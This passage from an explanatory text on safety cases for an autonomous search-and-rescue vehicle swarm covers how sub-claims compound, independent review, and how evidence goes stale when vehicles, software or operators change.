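In the search team's safety case, the main claim might be that if the command post fails, every vehicle reaches a safe state and the operators can later take all 12 back. It depends on several smaller claims, each with its own evidence and assumptions:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption that could prove false |
|---|---|---|
| Every vehicle detects the loss in time | Bench tests with real radios | All vehicles have the tested settings |
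| The fallbacks do not conflict | Computer checks of routes, heights and landing queues | The landing sites stay open |
| Every aircraft lands with power to spare | Measured landing times and battery use | No more than one landing is aborted |
| Three operators can take back 12 vehicles in 8 minutes | Exercises with injected faults | The operators are as practised as those tested |

The main claim is less certain than any of the four smaller claims because it depends on all of them. If each has an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 81%. A reviewer can use the table to find the weakest claim and ask for a better test of it.

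That will often be the claim about people. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025) argues that new divisions of work between people and machines need a body of relevant, reproducible research behind them. The paper is about electric aircraft that take off vertically, but the search team has the same problem, because its operators' 2-minute recovery time is an assumption until someone measures it under pressure.

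The writers of a safety case can also end up defending a decision already made, especially if they work for the company seeking approval. An independent reviewer should try to disprove the case and have the power to choose some of the faults injected in the trials. Even a good reviewer may miss a hazard that nobody has imagined, so the vehicles still need onboard monitors and conservative limits.

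### When old evidence stops applying

Test results apply only to the team as it was when engineers tested it. Dstl wants its swarm to adapt quickly to new technology and threats, so test results may soon describe an older version. If the search team flies 20 missions a month and updates its vehicles monthly, each version gets only 20 trials. Even if all 20 succeed, the rule of three applied to those trials alone gives an upper bound of about 15% on the failure rate.

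Engineers do not have to repeat every test after every update, because a change to the map display, for example, does not affect D4's brakes. The safety case shows which claims depend on the changed part. If an update changes D4's timeout, engineers need to repeat the 603 runs, the handover check and the landing calculations, but not the motor tests. The US Department of Defense calls for safety assessments of design changes, upgrades, and reused or off-the-shelf parts. A part that worked well in another vehicle may have relied on conditions that the new one lacks. Earlier results may also no longer hold for software that keeps learning, because its behaviour can change without anyone installing an update.

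A new vehicle type can weaken the test evidence for vehicles that have not changed. Suppose eight aircraft must share one pad, each has 12 minutes of reserve power, and each landing takes 90 seconds. All eight can land in exactly 12 minutes. Replacing D1 with a heavier drone that needs 150 seconds raises the total to 13 minutes, so the last aircraft to land runs out of power, even if it is an old one that passed every test.

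A new operator can also change recovery times. If a replacement for Operator 2 takes 3 minutes to recover each vehicle instead of 2, recovering four vehicles takes 12 minutes instead of 8. The commander can give the new operator fewer vehicles at first and repeat the recovery exercise before raising the number. The exercise should include the other two operators, because the new operator's habits may also slow their handovers.
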